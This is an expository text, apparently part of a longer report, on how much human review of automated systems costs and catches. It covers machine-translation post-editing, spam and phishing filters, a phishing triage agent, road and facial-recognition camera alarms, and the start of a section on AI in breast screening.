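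The trial also shows how much of a draft professionals leave unchanged. Without highlights, translators into Italian changed about 5 percent of the machine's text, and translators into Dutch about 14 percent. With highlights, the Italian group edited more than twice as much, but the Dutch group edited a third less. Whether a passage was left unchanged depended heavily on the translator, so an unchanged sentence is weak evidence that the draft was right.

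In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professionals post-edited news and medical texts that a language model had translated from English into Dutch. They worked without help, with two types of highlights, and with highlights plus a suggested correction. For example, in a sentence about finding out whether a plane is a Boeing, the software suggested replacing the Dutch for "discover" with the more natural phrase for "find out". The translator could insert the suggestion with a click.

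None of these aids produced a significant gain in speed or overall quality. Six of the eight translators believed the suggestions had made them faster. They accepted about half of the suggestions on average, with rates ranging from 27 to 77 percent. The group is too small to rule out a modest gain, and some people worked much faster with help while others slowed down.

The planted errors showed a clearer difference:

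| Help given | Planted serious errors fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Highlights from an error detector | 90.6% |
| Highlights from automatic corrections | 90.6% |
| Highlights with suggestions | 84.4% |

Without help, these experienced translators missed more than a third of the serious errors, although they had no time limit and knew their job was to correct the text. Their catch rate was much lower than the 90 percent assumed in the earlier cost examples. Each row covers only 32 chances to catch an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

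The results with highlighting are a best case, because the error detector found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and Van Tellingen and colleagues marked the other five by hand. If translators fixed 90.6 percent of the errors the detector found and 62.5 percent of those it missed, they would fix about 82 percent overall, which is still a real improvement. The figure would be lower if people came to rely on the highlights and read the rest less carefully.

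A second reader may help more. If a reviser also caught 62.5 percent of serious errors, and missed them independently of the post-editor, the two would both miss only 14 percent. In practice they would both miss more, because a careful reader is more likely to miss an error that another careful reader has missed. The reviser also adds the cost of another full reading, whereas highlights cost almost nothing.

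### Predicting which drafts need a person

The program that marked likely errors in both trials does quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Developers usually train such a program on source sentences, machine drafts and the ratings or error marks that people gave those drafts. Given a new source sentence and its draft, the program scores the whole sentence, marks suspicious words, or does both. Another method uses the translation model's uncertainty about each word it wrote.

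Agencies use the scores to sort drafts, a practice that Sarti and colleagues describe as widespread in the industry. As with other reject rules, sentences that score above a threshold get little or no review, and a post-editor checks the rest.

When post-editors skip sentences with good machine drafts, they save a smaller share of their time than the share of the text they skip, because good drafts are the quickest to check. In a made-up example, 40 percent of a text's words are in good drafts that take 3.2 seconds per word to check, and the other 60 percent take 7 seconds per word to check and correct. Leaving the good drafts unread would save 23 percent of the post-editor's time.

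The trials give some reason for caution about skipping sentences, although neither tested it, since people reviewed every sentence in both. Translators in *QE4PE* changed only about a quarter of the text that the trained program highlighted. Depending on the language, 67 to 78 percent of their changes fell outside the highlights. Many of those changes were probably matters of taste, but an editor who read only the highlighted words would have missed them.

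The program's scores for the medical texts also did not rise after post-editing, although human assessors judged the edited texts clearly better. An agency that relied on such scores could release drafts that a specialist would have improved. Highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty did better in one respect, marking every planted error. That test probably overstates how well they work, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and a model is more likely to be uncertain about words it didn't choose.

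### When nobody checks the translation

Much machine translation reaches readers without a human check. Web browsers translate pages as people open them, and shopping and messaging services translate product reviews and chats. Having a person check such text would cost more than most of the errors in it, and would also delay chats.

The earlier break-even formula, c / [s(L − r)], shows how widely the case for checking varies. Suppose that a translator costs $40 an hour and reads at 3.2 seconds per word, the speed at which the Czech translators went over a finished translation. Checking a 20-word sentence then costs about 70 cents. Suppose also that the translator catches 62.5 percent of serious errors, as in the Dutch trial without highlights, and that repairs are free. The losses in this table are invented:

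| Text | Loss from one serious error | Checking pays if serious errors are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| Product review | $1 | Never pays |
| Online help page | $50 | 1 sentence in 45 |
| Contract clause or dosage instruction | $10,000 | 1 sentence in 9,000 |

Checking the product review would cost more than it saved even if every sentence contained a serious error. An agency would need about 27,000 sentences in a row without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that checking the contract was no longer worthwhile. Few agencies could afford such a test for one language pair and one kind of contract.

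The loss from an error also depends on who reads the text and what they do next. Someone puzzled by a chat message can ask what it meant, and a shopper can read another review. A patient who follows a mistranslated dosage may have no reason to doubt it, and an error in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties are in court. The possible loss also grows with the number of readers, while the cost of checking the translation stays the same.

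Vasconcellos and colleagues report that by 1991 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, was using one translation engine for two jobs. For Japanese subtitles on foreign news, operators edited the text before and after translation, because NHK was responsible for what it told the public. Reporters received rough translations of an international news wire, produced without human involvement, because they only needed to judge quickly which stories mattered.

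Canada's government now divides its work in a similar way. Public servants can use an AI tool called GCtranslate to translate routine text themselves, while professional translators handle more complex work. The tool translated over 300 million words in little more than a year, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Staff translators assess the quality of its results, but because the tool is self-service, the person best placed to catch an error in a particular document is often the employee who requested the translation, who may not read both languages well.

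In 2024, almost half a century after METEO began, the Canadian weather service still had people check the translations of its warnings. Forecasters write part of each warning in their own words, and the service has to publish the warning in English and French at the same time. A machine drafted the translation, and specialist translators, on call day and night, corrected it. For the most urgent jobs, they had to finish within two minutes 90 percent of the time, according to Environment Canada's *Demande d'information concernant les modèles d'intelligence artificielle pour la traduction de textes* (2024). An average alert or bulletin had 55 words, so finishing one in two minutes meant working at 1,650 words an hour, faster than most post-editing jobs in Terribile's records.

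Delaying a warning can also be dangerous, so checking the translation carries its own risk. In 2026 the same department, now called Environment and Climate Change Canada, asked suppliers to show that a tool could translate such text "WITHOUT human intervention" (*Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*).

The department issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins in the year to March 2023, enough for a serious test. If 3,000 messages, or about four weeks' worth, contained no errors, the department could rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 or higher. At just below that rate, up to 39 faulty messages a year could still reach the public. The sample would also have to cover every season, because correctly translated blizzard warnings in January would be weak evidence that tornado warnings in July would be translated correctly.

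## Spam filtering, where almost no message is reviewed

Gmail's software blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Even at two seconds per email, checking them all by hand would require about 330,000 people working at any moment, day and night. Covering those shifts would take around 1.4 million full-time staff, not counting anyone needed to check the messages Gmail lets through.

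All that checking would prevent little loss per message. An ordinary spam email that reaches the inbox takes a few seconds to delete. A wanted message in the spam folder is a bigger problem, but the recipient can usually get it back. Email providers therefore let the filter act alone and leave users to correct it. The main exception is phishing, in which criminals try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. One missed phishing email can do serious damage, and most paid human review is devoted to phishing.

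### From the sender to the folder

The receiving service checks the sender before it considers the text. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and can add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). Since February 2024 Gmail has required every sender to use at least one of the two, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. Senders must also keep their spam rate, the share of delivered messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.3 percent. Emailexpert's *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target* reports that Gmail now warns senders when the rate passes 0.1 percent. If a company has 5,000 messages delivered, 15 complaints reach the 0.3 percent limit and can affect what happens to the other recipients' copies.

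The filter then scores the content. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested a simple early method. During training, the software counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If "adult" appeared in 10 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate messages, its presence would multiply the odds of spam by 100. The software adjusts the odds for each word on its list, treating the words as independent, and converts the result into a probability. Modern filters use many more signals, but somebody still has to decide how high a score justifies blocking a message.

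Errors are easy to reverse when mail goes to the spam folder, but most blocked mail doesn't go there. *VB ESA* (2026) describes a May 2026 test in which the testing company Virus Bulletin sent the same 25,610 spam emails through two Microsoft 365 setups. By its counts, Microsoft's built-in filter put 28 to 30 percent in the Junk folder. It held another 22 to 40 percent in quarantine, a separate store that users can open only through a special portal, if at all. It rejected another 31 to 48 percent, which never reached a mailbox.

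Each correction by a user gives the provider a labeled example for training the next version of the filter.

### The total cost ratio

Androutsopoulos and colleagues assume that blocking a legitimate message is λ (lambda) times as costly as missing a spam. If a message has a probability p of being spam, delivering it has an expected cost of p and blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − p). Blocking is the better choice when

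p > λ / (1 + λ)

To judge a whole filter, they compare its errors with the cost of having no filter, in which case the user deletes every spam by hand:

total cost ratio = all spam / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam missed)

A ratio above 1 means the filter is better than having no filter. Suppose 1,000 spam messages arrive, and the filter misses 100 of them and blocks 2 legitimate messages.

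| λ | Threshold | What happens to a blocked message | Total cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The sender has to resend it, and the recipient doesn't mind | 1,000/102 = 9.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | The sender has to resend it, and this extra work counts | 1,000/118 = 8.5 |
| 999 | 0.999 | The filter deletes it | 1,000/2,098 = 0.48 |

The filter makes the same errors in all three cases, but it saves most of the work in the first two and is worse than no filter in the third. It breaks even when λ is 450. A filter like this can safely sort mail but shouldn't delete any.

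In the first two rows, the filter returns a message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, perhaps after answering a riddle to prove that they are not a robot. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion paper, considers a filter that flags suspicious messages but leaves them in the mailbox, which is closer to a spam folder. A spam folder also keeps λ low, provided that the user checks it.

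The researchers tried their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams that one of them had received. With the threshold at 0.999, one version caught 74 percent of the spam but blocked about two legitimate messages, for a ratio of 0.23. Another version caught about 63 percent and blocked no legitimate messages, for a ratio of 2.86. That success disappeared when they used a different number of words or less training data.

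Even the test in which the filter blocked no legitimate messages was weak evidence for using it. The filter caught 63 percent of the spam, which saved about 300 deletions. At λ = 999, that benefit would outweigh the harm only if the filter blocked no more than about one legitimate message in 8,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 24,000 legitimate messages without an error, ten times as many as the researchers had. They concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted the messages it blocked.

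### How often current filters are wrong

Testers still have far more spam than legitimate mail, partly because people's real mail is private. In the largest recent test, Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through 11 products over 16 days in May. The table also includes the Microsoft test and Google's own figures.

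| Filter | Source of the figures | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial products | Răileanu and Luca | 99.4% to 99.99% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd Premium | Răileanu and Luca | 93.0% | 2 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd, free version | Răileanu and Luca | 68.0% | 39 of 1,177 |
| Microsoft 365, built-in filter | Virus Bulletin | 99.6% | 5 of 376 |
| Gmail | Google | Over 99.9% | Under 0.05% (in 2015) |

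Zero errors in 1,177 messages does not rule out a true rate of one in 400. At that rate, someone who receives 40 wanted messages a day would lose one every ten days. The published results may also make the industry look better than it is, because half of the products were tested on condition that their results stayed private. A perfect score in one test also does not guarantee one in the next. Coro, one of the nine, had blocked 0.38 percent of legitimate messages in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025).

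Microsoft's five errors in 376 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5 to 3 percent. All five messages went to the Junk folder, where their recipients could have found them. Virus Bulletin warns against drawing conclusions about Microsoft 365 in general, since the result depends on the account's settings and the mix of messages.

Google's user page states the 99.9 percent figure without explaining how it was measured. Google can't count the spam it misses unless users report it or its software recognizes it later. The figure for wanted mail comes from a Gmail manager's blog post, *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* (Somanchi, 2015), and is too old to describe the present filter. Microsoft (2026) reports that, in its own benchmark of customers' real mail, its Defender software missed 59 percent fewer serious threats before delivery than the next-best rival. It gives no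 rate for legitimate mail blocked.

Virus Bulletin combines both kinds of error into one score by subtracting five times the false positive rate from the share of spam caught. Because the test contained 83 times as many spams as legitimate messages, blocking one legitimate message lowered a product's score as much as missing about 410 spams. The penalty is therefore much closer to λ = 999 than the factor of five makes it appear.

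### Users as unpaid reviewers

Here is a rough estimate of the time it takes to check a spam folder. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen, which works out to about six blocked spams per user per day. If a user receives 40 wanted messages a day and the filter misfiles one in 2,000, the upper limit of Google's 2015 figure, one wanted message will land in the spam folder every 50 days, among nearly 300 spams. At a second per subject line, finding it takes about five minutes. The search is worthwhile if the message is a job offer, but not if it is a shop's newsletter. The user may also overlook the message, since people often miss rare targets.

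Searching is faster, but it only helps people who know that a message is missing. O'Brien (2026), in *Gmail Emails Going to Spam or Trash*, advises typing "in:anywhere" before a name or word, which makes Gmail include the spam folder and the trash in the search. Users can then press "Not spam" and add the sender to their contacts.

For the same reason, lost mail is rarely documented. The recipient doesn't know the message existed, and the sender may assume the recipient ignored it. One harmless case became public because the recipient was a technology blogger. Amit Agarwal recounts in *Google Press Releases Caught By Gmail Spam Filters* that Gmail marked two of Google's own press releases as spam, although they came from an official Google address. Nobody can use such anecdotes to estimate how much mail is lost in total.

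Unlike a filter, users know what they want to read. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two large language models and found them good at detecting phishing but poor at separating spam from valid mail, because that boundary is subjective. Some people may want a newsletter that others consider spam. In Virus Bulletin's test, Zoho Mail blocked none of the 1,177 ordinary legitimate messages but 2 of the 53 newsletters. Kumaran acknowledges that retailers, nonprofits and political groups also question how Gmail classifies their bulk mail.

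Nobody pays users for this work, so it doesn't appear in any provider's costs. If each Gmail user spent ten seconds a week on the spam folder, the total would be nearly 7 million hours a week, equal to the work of 170,000 full-time employees. Providers also rely on users' reports to measure how well filtering works. Wen writes that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year before. That drop could be due to better filtering or to scams that fewer people recognize.

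### Judging reported phishing

Many organizations ask employees to report suspicious emails, which security analysts then investigate. Microsoft, which sells software to reduce this work, estimates that more than 90 percent of the reports are false alarms in most organizations and that an investigation often takes over 25 minutes. At those rates, 500 reports a week would occupy five full-time analysts, who would spend about four hours for each real phishing email they found.

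Microsoft's software includes an AI agent that closes the reports of suspicious emails it judges harmless and passes the rest to analysts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a test of the agent, run for the company with 167 professional analysts. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono invented some wrong verdicts to see how analysts would respond. These lowered the agent's precision and recall to about 80 percent, close to what Microsoft had measured on larger samples.

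If the agent made no errors, analysts using it would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without it. About 83 percent of the gain came from the shorter, prioritized queue, and the rest from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. With precision and recall at 80 percent, analysts would still find five times as many per minute, but the agent would close 20 of every 100 malicious emails before an analyst saw them. Analysts would wrongly dismiss about 10 of the other 80 and catch 70, while analysts without AI caught 79. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of protection.

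Bono also had analysts review the emails that the agent had called harmless. When that verdict was wrong, 46 percent of the analysts who saw it missed the malicious email, compared with 17 percent of analysts working without AI. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts who saw its verdict were not significantly more likely to call the email malicious, though both groups did so about half the time. Bono concludes that it isn't worth having analysts recheck emails that the agent calls harmless.

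Such a recheck would take a lot of time for each attack it found. If 12 percent of 1,000 reports were malicious, an agent with 80 percent precision and recall would close about 880 reports, including 24 malicious ones. The analysts in the trial needed about two minutes per email, with the evidence already collected for them. At that rate, rechecking all 880 would take about 29 hours and find 13 of the 24, which is more than two hours for each one found. A company could instead give analysts a random sample with the agent's verdicts hidden. The analysts without AI caught 83 percent of the same emails, so this would give a much better idea of how many attacks the agent was closing by mistake.

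Customers can also send suspicious messages to Microsoft. According to Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, human graders used to judge most of these messages, and customers often waited several hours. In November 2025 Microsoft introduced a system of language models to do much of the grading, with some human review. Its verdicts come with the warning "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check it for accuracy." Microsoft explains that the customer's administrators can dispute a verdict through the same website and release legitimate messages from quarantine.

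### Spam written by AI

AI was writing about 51 percent of spam by April 2025, according to a study that Columbia Engineering describes. The study covered malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had already detected, so it can't show whether AI-written spam is more likely to get through. The researchers found that attackers used AI mainly to improve their language, not to change their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that attackers also seemed to be testing reworded versions of the same message to see which got past filters.

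Rewording makes spam harder to filter because the clearest sign of spam is that thousands of people receive the same message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noted that a message is spam because it is mass-mailed, not because of its content. AI can now give every recipient a different text and a different attachment. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that security teams see thousands of file fingerprints that never recur, which makes lists of known threats less useful. In 2025, 18 percent of the malicious emails it describes were conversational. They asked the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task, and often contained no link or file to inspect.

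Personalized messages also deceive more people. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails tailored by AI got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated messages fooled 54 percent of recipients, the same share as messages by human experts, and estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Each email that a filter misses may therefore do more harm than before. Language models can also help defenders. In the 2026 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate ones.

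Some attackers get past the sender checks by sending mail through trusted services. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email that threatened Danish recipients with the suspension of their web domains. The attacker sent it as a support ticket through Jira, a widely used business program, so it carried a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian. Another attacker apparently took over a company's Microsoft 365 account and sent a purchase order from it. The email itself looked harmless, but an attached Word document contained the dangerous link. Engineers can't block Jira or Microsoft 365, because a lot of legitimate mail comes from both, so they have to find other signals, such as where a link in an attachment leads.

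So far the best filters still catch nearly all phishing emails. In Virus Bulletin's test, the nine commercial products that blocked no ordinary legitimate mail each caught at least 99.5 percent of them. Providers can also remove a message from the inbox after delivery, once they recognize the threat, but this helps only if the recipient hasn't yet acted on it. Between February and April 2026, Microsoft's software made about 96 percent of these removals of malicious mail for customers who also used another company's filter.

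## Image alerts, where a person confirms each alarm

A misfiled email usually wastes a few minutes of its recipient's time, but a mistake by a roadside or police camera can lead to a fine or a street search. Agencies that use software to find offenses, wanted people or weapons in camera images therefore usually have a person confirm each alarm before anyone acts on it. The share of that person's time spent on false alarms depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

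### A million images with 100 targets

Suppose software examines a million images, 100 of which contain a target. It detects 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless images.

| | Target | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Software passes it | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |

At five seconds per image, a person would need about 1,400 hours to check every image and an hour and a half to check only the flagged ones. The software removes 99.9 percent of the viewing, but about 91 percent of the flagged images are false alarms.

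Better recall would barely change this. Even if the software found all 100 targets, 91 percent of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 10,500, instead of one in 1,000. When targets are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones if the share of harmless images flagged exceeds the recall multiplied by the base rate.

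The reviewer's mistakes also matter more. A reviewer who confirms 95 percent of the real alarms and 2 percent of the false ones would pass on 90 real targets and 20 harmless images, so nearly one confirmed alarm in five would be wrong. A second reviewer with the same error rates would remove almost all of the 20 harmless images if the two made their mistakes independently.

A successful system can also make its own alarms less reliable. If road cameras deterred half the offenders, only 50 targets would remain in a million images, and 95 percent of the alarms would be false, even though the software had not changed.

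### Two levels of strictness

People check the alarms from both Queensland's road cameras and the London Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras, but the share of false alarms differs greatly between the two systems.

| | Queensland road cameras, 2024 | London police cameras, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by software | 208.4 million assessments | Over 3 million faces |
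| Alarms | 2.7 million | 2,077 |
| Share confirmed | 5% at the first review | 99.5% |
| Who confirms | A contractor's employee, then two officials | Officers near the camera |
| Cost of a false alarm that gets through | A fine to pay or contest | A police stop |

Queensland issued one fine for about every 1,800 assessments, so its targets were several times as common as in the example. Its reviewers still rejected most alarms because the software flagged so much. If the first reviewer's rejections were all correct, the software wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of everything it examined, 12 times the rate in the example. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the transport department's contract sets performance targets for how accurately the AI selects photos for human review, and the department audits the results weekly. The revenue office's feedback on the AI also goes to the company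 that runs it.

In London, software compares each passing face with a watchlist, which in 2026 usually held 17,000 to 18,000 images. If the similarity score passes a threshold, nearby officers receive an alert and decide what to do. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The other ten were false. There was about one correct alert for every 1,450 faces and one false alert for every 300,000.

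The share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to South West Londoner.

The difference between Queensland and London makes sense given what a check involves. Rejecting a bad photo takes a Queensland reviewer a few seconds, and the driver never knows. A police officer may have to stop someone in the street to find out whether a match is right, so the check itself can harm an innocent person. That justifies a much stricter threshold, even if the cameras then miss more wanted people.

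### What happens after an alarm

A confirmed alarm doesn't always call for action. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 21 deployments of live facial recognition in January, in which cameras picked up about 307,000 faces and raised 200 alerts. The force recorded all but two alerts as correct. Officers made 112 arrests, 23 alerts had some other outcome, and 65 led to no action. One reason for taking no action is that the watchlist includes people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying court orders. A correct match can be someone who has done nothing wrong that day.

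The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers never stopped four of the ten people whom the software misidentified in 2024–25, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. None was arrested. In an earlier case, in February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The officers had much better evidence than the camera did but still gave its match too much weight. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court. According to the Metropolitan Police, the court ruled in 2026 that the force's use of the technology was lawful.

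Eight of the ten misidentified people were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about one time in 18. If 40 percent were, that would happen about one time in 80.

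A stricter threshold can reduce such differences by removing most false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another product on video of London crowds. At a threshold of 50, false alert rates differed significantly between demographic groups. At 55, only three of the 401 volunteers triggered a false alert, too few to compare groups, and at 61 none did.

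Wrong fines can also get through. Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines after its AI-assisted cameras began work in October 2025. Within about six months it had revoked some 2,000 of them, worth 1.1 million Australian dollars, according to OverSixty. WhichCar says the revoked fines were issued incorrectly and reports that the state revoked 60 percent of the fines it reviewed after drivers challenged them. On those figures, drivers challenged only about 6 percent of the fines.

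The state's road safety minister gave a different explanation. Smy reports for the motoring site CarExpert that, according to the minister, the government had waived a number of fines for people caught several times in quick succession, before they knew about the cameras. The number of revoked fines is therefore a poor measure of the cameras' errors, because it includes some real offenses and leaves out any wrong fines that drivers paid without contesting.

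### Similar software, different crowds

The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began its own trial of facial recognition at busy London stations, and the results show how much the value of an alert depends on who walks past. The Croydon row in this table covers a six-month pilot in south London in which the Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras instead of a van.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct results |
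|---|---|---|---|
| London police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 2,067 alerts |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | Over 170 arrests |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | None |

The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police and from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the station figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). All three operations had roughly one false alert for every 300,000 to 470,000 faces. An alert in the street was almost certain to be right, but the only alert at the stations was wrong.

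Big Brother Watch calls the station trial a failure. It certainly produced little for a trial that scanned 330,000 people, but the figures don't show whether the software worked. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or the cameras missed those who did. In August the railway police extended the trial until November and added Underground stations, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

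### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland was with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Minutes after the student pocketed the empty bag, police officers arrived and pointed guns. They handcuffed and searched the student and found only the bag, the student told The Baltimore Banner. In an interview quoted by ABC17 News, the student recalled wondering, "was I about to die?"

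The school system uses software from the company Omnilert to look for guns in the pictures from more than 7,000 cameras. Each alert goes to trained safety staff, who either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

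| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

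The reviewers correctly canceled the alert within two minutes. The principal did not know this, according to a school system spokesperson cited in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, and reported the alert 11 minutes after the cancellation. The report went to the school's officer and then to the precinct, bypassing the reviewers. A member of the police department had helped cancel the alert, but the officers who responded were still looking for someone with a weapon.

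Omnilert blamed the lighting, the bag's colors and the way the student was holding it. Software that examines so many pictures will inevitably confuse some objects with guns. If each of the 7,000 cameras raised just one false alarm a year, the staff would have to cancel 19 a day. If the cancellation procedure failed for one in 1,000 of those alarms, police would go to a school for no reason about seven times a year.

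The school system promised to remind staff of the procedure in annual training and told administrators to contact its safety or school directors if they had concerns. The police department said it would remind school officers of the after-hours rules. These measures still depend on a worried principal remembering the right procedure. If administrators had been sent alerts only after reviewers confirmed them, this chain of calls would not have happened. But the principal would learn of a real gun a minute or two later.

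Police defended their response, but WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers questioning the alert. By the measures used for most such systems, the review succeeded, because people caught the software's error quickly. An agency that counted only confirmed and canceled alerts would miss the failure. To find such failures, it would also have to compare police callouts with canceled alerts.

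### Errors that nobody sees

Reviewers see every false alarm, so an agency can count them and ask the software's maker to reduce them. Nobody looks at the images that raised no alarm, so missed targets go unseen. The Queensland Audit Office's accuracy statistics cover assessments, reviews and fines, but not missed offenses. In the Australian state of Victoria, officers also check only the images the AI flags, according to the state government.

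An operator who judges software only by its false alarms can make it worse without noticing. Suppose the operator in the million-image example raised the threshold, cutting false alarms from 1,000 to 200 and recall from 95 to 60 percent. The share of alarms that were real would rise from 9 to 23 percent, and reviewers would have far fewer alarms to check. But the number of missed targets would rise from 5 to 40, and nobody would notice because reviewers see only the images that trigger an alarm.

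Some misses are discovered without anyone looking for them. If a wildfire camera misses a fire, the fire usually grows until somebody reports it, so the operator can compare the alarms with a list of known fires. When the road cameras miss a driver, nothing later reveals the miss. Misses are even harder to find for software that scans private files for images of child abuse, because staff would have to search through innocent people's photographs.

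### Estimating recall from a sample

An operator can estimate the number of missed targets by having people check a random sample of the images that raised no alarm:

missed targets ≈ unflagged images × (targets found in the sample / sample size)

recall ≈ real alarms / (real alarms + missed targets)

Queensland's software passed about 205.7 million assessments in 2024 without an alarm. Suppose people had checked 100,000 of these and found 14 offenses (an invented number). That would suggest the software missed about 28,800 offenses that year. If the 114,000 fines represent the real alarms, recall would be about 80 percent. Because 14 is a small number, the true recall could be anywhere from about 70 to 88 percent.

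At five seconds per check, the sample would take about 139 hours, adding less than 4 percent to the time the contractor's staff spend on flagged assessments. The operator would have to draw the sample before the system deleted the images, and would need to protect the privacy of drivers who had done nothing wrong.

The people checking the sample would also miss some offenses, especially when only one image in 7,000 contains one. The operator could mix in photographs of known offenses to measure how many the checkers catch. If they caught 70 percent of these, the 14 offenses they found in the sample would imply that it contained about 20, and estimated recall would fall to 73 percent.

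Random sampling works less well when missed targets are extremely rare. In the million-image example, only one unflagged image in 200,000 contains a target. If people checked 10,000 of them and found no targets, they could be 95 percent confident only that recall was above 24 percent. To show that recall was at least 90 percent, they would have to check about 238,000 images without finding a target, which would take 330 hours. Software with a true recall of 95 percent would pass that test only about one time in four.

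It is more efficient to review the images that scored just below the software's alert threshold, because many missed targets are likely to be among them. If 10,000 images fell in that range and contained four of the five missed targets, a careful reviewer could find those four in about 14 hours. The operator would still need to check a random sample of the remaining images, because the software may have given some targets very low scores.

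### Planting people in the crowd

Facial recognition needs a different test, because a person looking at a random passerby can't tell whether that face is among 18,000 on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory used video of people whose identities the testers already knew. During five police deployments in London in 2022, 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, walked past the cameras among the crowd. The testers asked each volunteer to walk past ten times and have a badge scanned each time, so that they could count how often the software should have recognized someone.

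The laboratory later ran Corsight's software on the video, using a list that included the volunteers' photographs. With the threshold at 55, the software recognized the volunteers 89 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another day in Piccadilly Circus, a wider range than the laboratory found between demographic groups.

A larger watchlist did not change recall, but it greatly increased false alerts, because every added face is another chance of a wrong match. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 passersby with a list of 1,800 images and one per 5,700 with a list of 18,000. At the higher rate, scanning three million people would produce more than 500 false alerts, compared with the ten that the Metropolitan Police recorded using different software and its own threshold.

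Recall is probably lower in real police work than in the test. The testers used recent, well-lit photographs of the volunteers, taken to police standards, and asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. POST notes that facial recognition is less accurate with old or low-resolution custody photographs. A wanted person may also hide their face. Even if the Metropolitan Police's software also had a recall of 89 percent, its 2,067 correct alerts would mean it had missed people on the watchlist about 255 times.

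## Breast screening, where AI takes over part of the reading

Missed cancers are usually found eventually, unlike drivers whom road cameras miss. Breast screening programs can therefore find out whether replacing some human reading with AI does harm, although it takes about two years.

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, a set of four X-ray images. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the program recalls the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, and either can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

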